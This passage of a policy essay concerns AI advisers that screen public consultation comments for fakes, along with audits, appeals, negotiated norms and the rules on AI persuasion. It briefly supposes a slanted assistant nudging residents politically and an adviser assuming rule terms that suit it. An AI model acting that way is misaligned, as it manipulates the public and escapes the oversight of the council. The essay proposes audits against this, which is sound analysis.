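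The errors may also favor one side. Goodin argues in the same book that officials can sometimes judge people's interests better than the people themselves, partly because officials have no personal stake. That argument fails when an AI company's model has to decide whether opposition to data centers is genuine, because the company has a stake in the answer.

The adviser should publish the original figure, its own adjusted figure, the evidence for the adjustment, and the adjustment's drawbacks. It can share some details of its detection methods only with an auditor, because publishing them would help fakers. It should tell people when it excludes their comments and let them appeal to a human. It should do the same for any group whose members it describes as deceived, because that finding can do more damage than losing a few comments.

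Auditors from outside the government can examine a random sample of excluded responses. If they had checked 100 of the 90,835 responses that officials labeled fraudulent in Britain's vaping consultation and found none from real people, as many as 3 percent of the total, or about 2,700, could still have come from real people. Auditors should also give the adviser the same case with the two sides swapped, to check whether it is judging the evidence or finding manipulation only when the shift favors the charge.

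The elected council should make the final decision, although its members have interests too. Members who oppose the charge will welcome a finding that its supporters were deceived. That is a reason to settle the rules before a consultation begins, when nobody knows which side the rules will help.

Agreeing on rules in advance is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. They want each AI system to follow norms that the people affected have negotiated for its role, instead of adding up everyone's preferences. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of outcomes. Residents who are divided over the charge might all accept that fake comments do not count, and that real ones do even if the writer got the idea from a party.

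No council can negotiate a rule for every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could also follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems approximate an ideal agreement when resources are limited. For example, a standing rule could deal with form letters, while a finding of deception would require a full hearing. But an adviser that relies on hypothetical agreement can assume whatever terms suit it, so the council should regularly review the rules the adviser has filled in.

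Kazeev and Phan raise a different objection, that people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. For instance, a majority might agree to ignore comments from an unpopular minority. Kazeev and Phan would prevent some abuses by making accuracy, honesty and lawfulness non-negotiable. That seems right for the adviser's own conduct, since no vote should permit it to lie to residents. But these fixed standards don't settle how to count opinions, and whoever defines them gains some of the power that appeals and audits should restrain.

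### What developers do now

AI companies have begun to ask the public how their models should behave. In its collective constitutional AI project, Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this approach as a step toward agreed norms. OpenAI instead asked people about issues that its Model Spec already covered. The public had more say over the starting point in Anthropic's project, but each company decided what to do with the answers.

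If a company repeats the exercise, it should ask some of the same people again. It should also record how much each participant uses its chatbot, since some may have picked up their views from it.

Published rules on persuasion cover only part of the problem. Franklin and colleagues describe a draft of the European Union's AI Act that banned subliminal techniques if they distorted people's behavior and caused physical or psychological harm. The final law also covers deceptive techniques, but the ban still applies only where there is significant harm. A slanted assistant that nudged residents toward supporting a charge for driving might not meet that condition.

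The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec allowed models to write general political persuasion but not material designed to manipulate particular individuals or demographic groups. In the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, personal targeting added little, and the most persuasive instruction was to use facts and evidence, which a rule against targeting would not have prevented.
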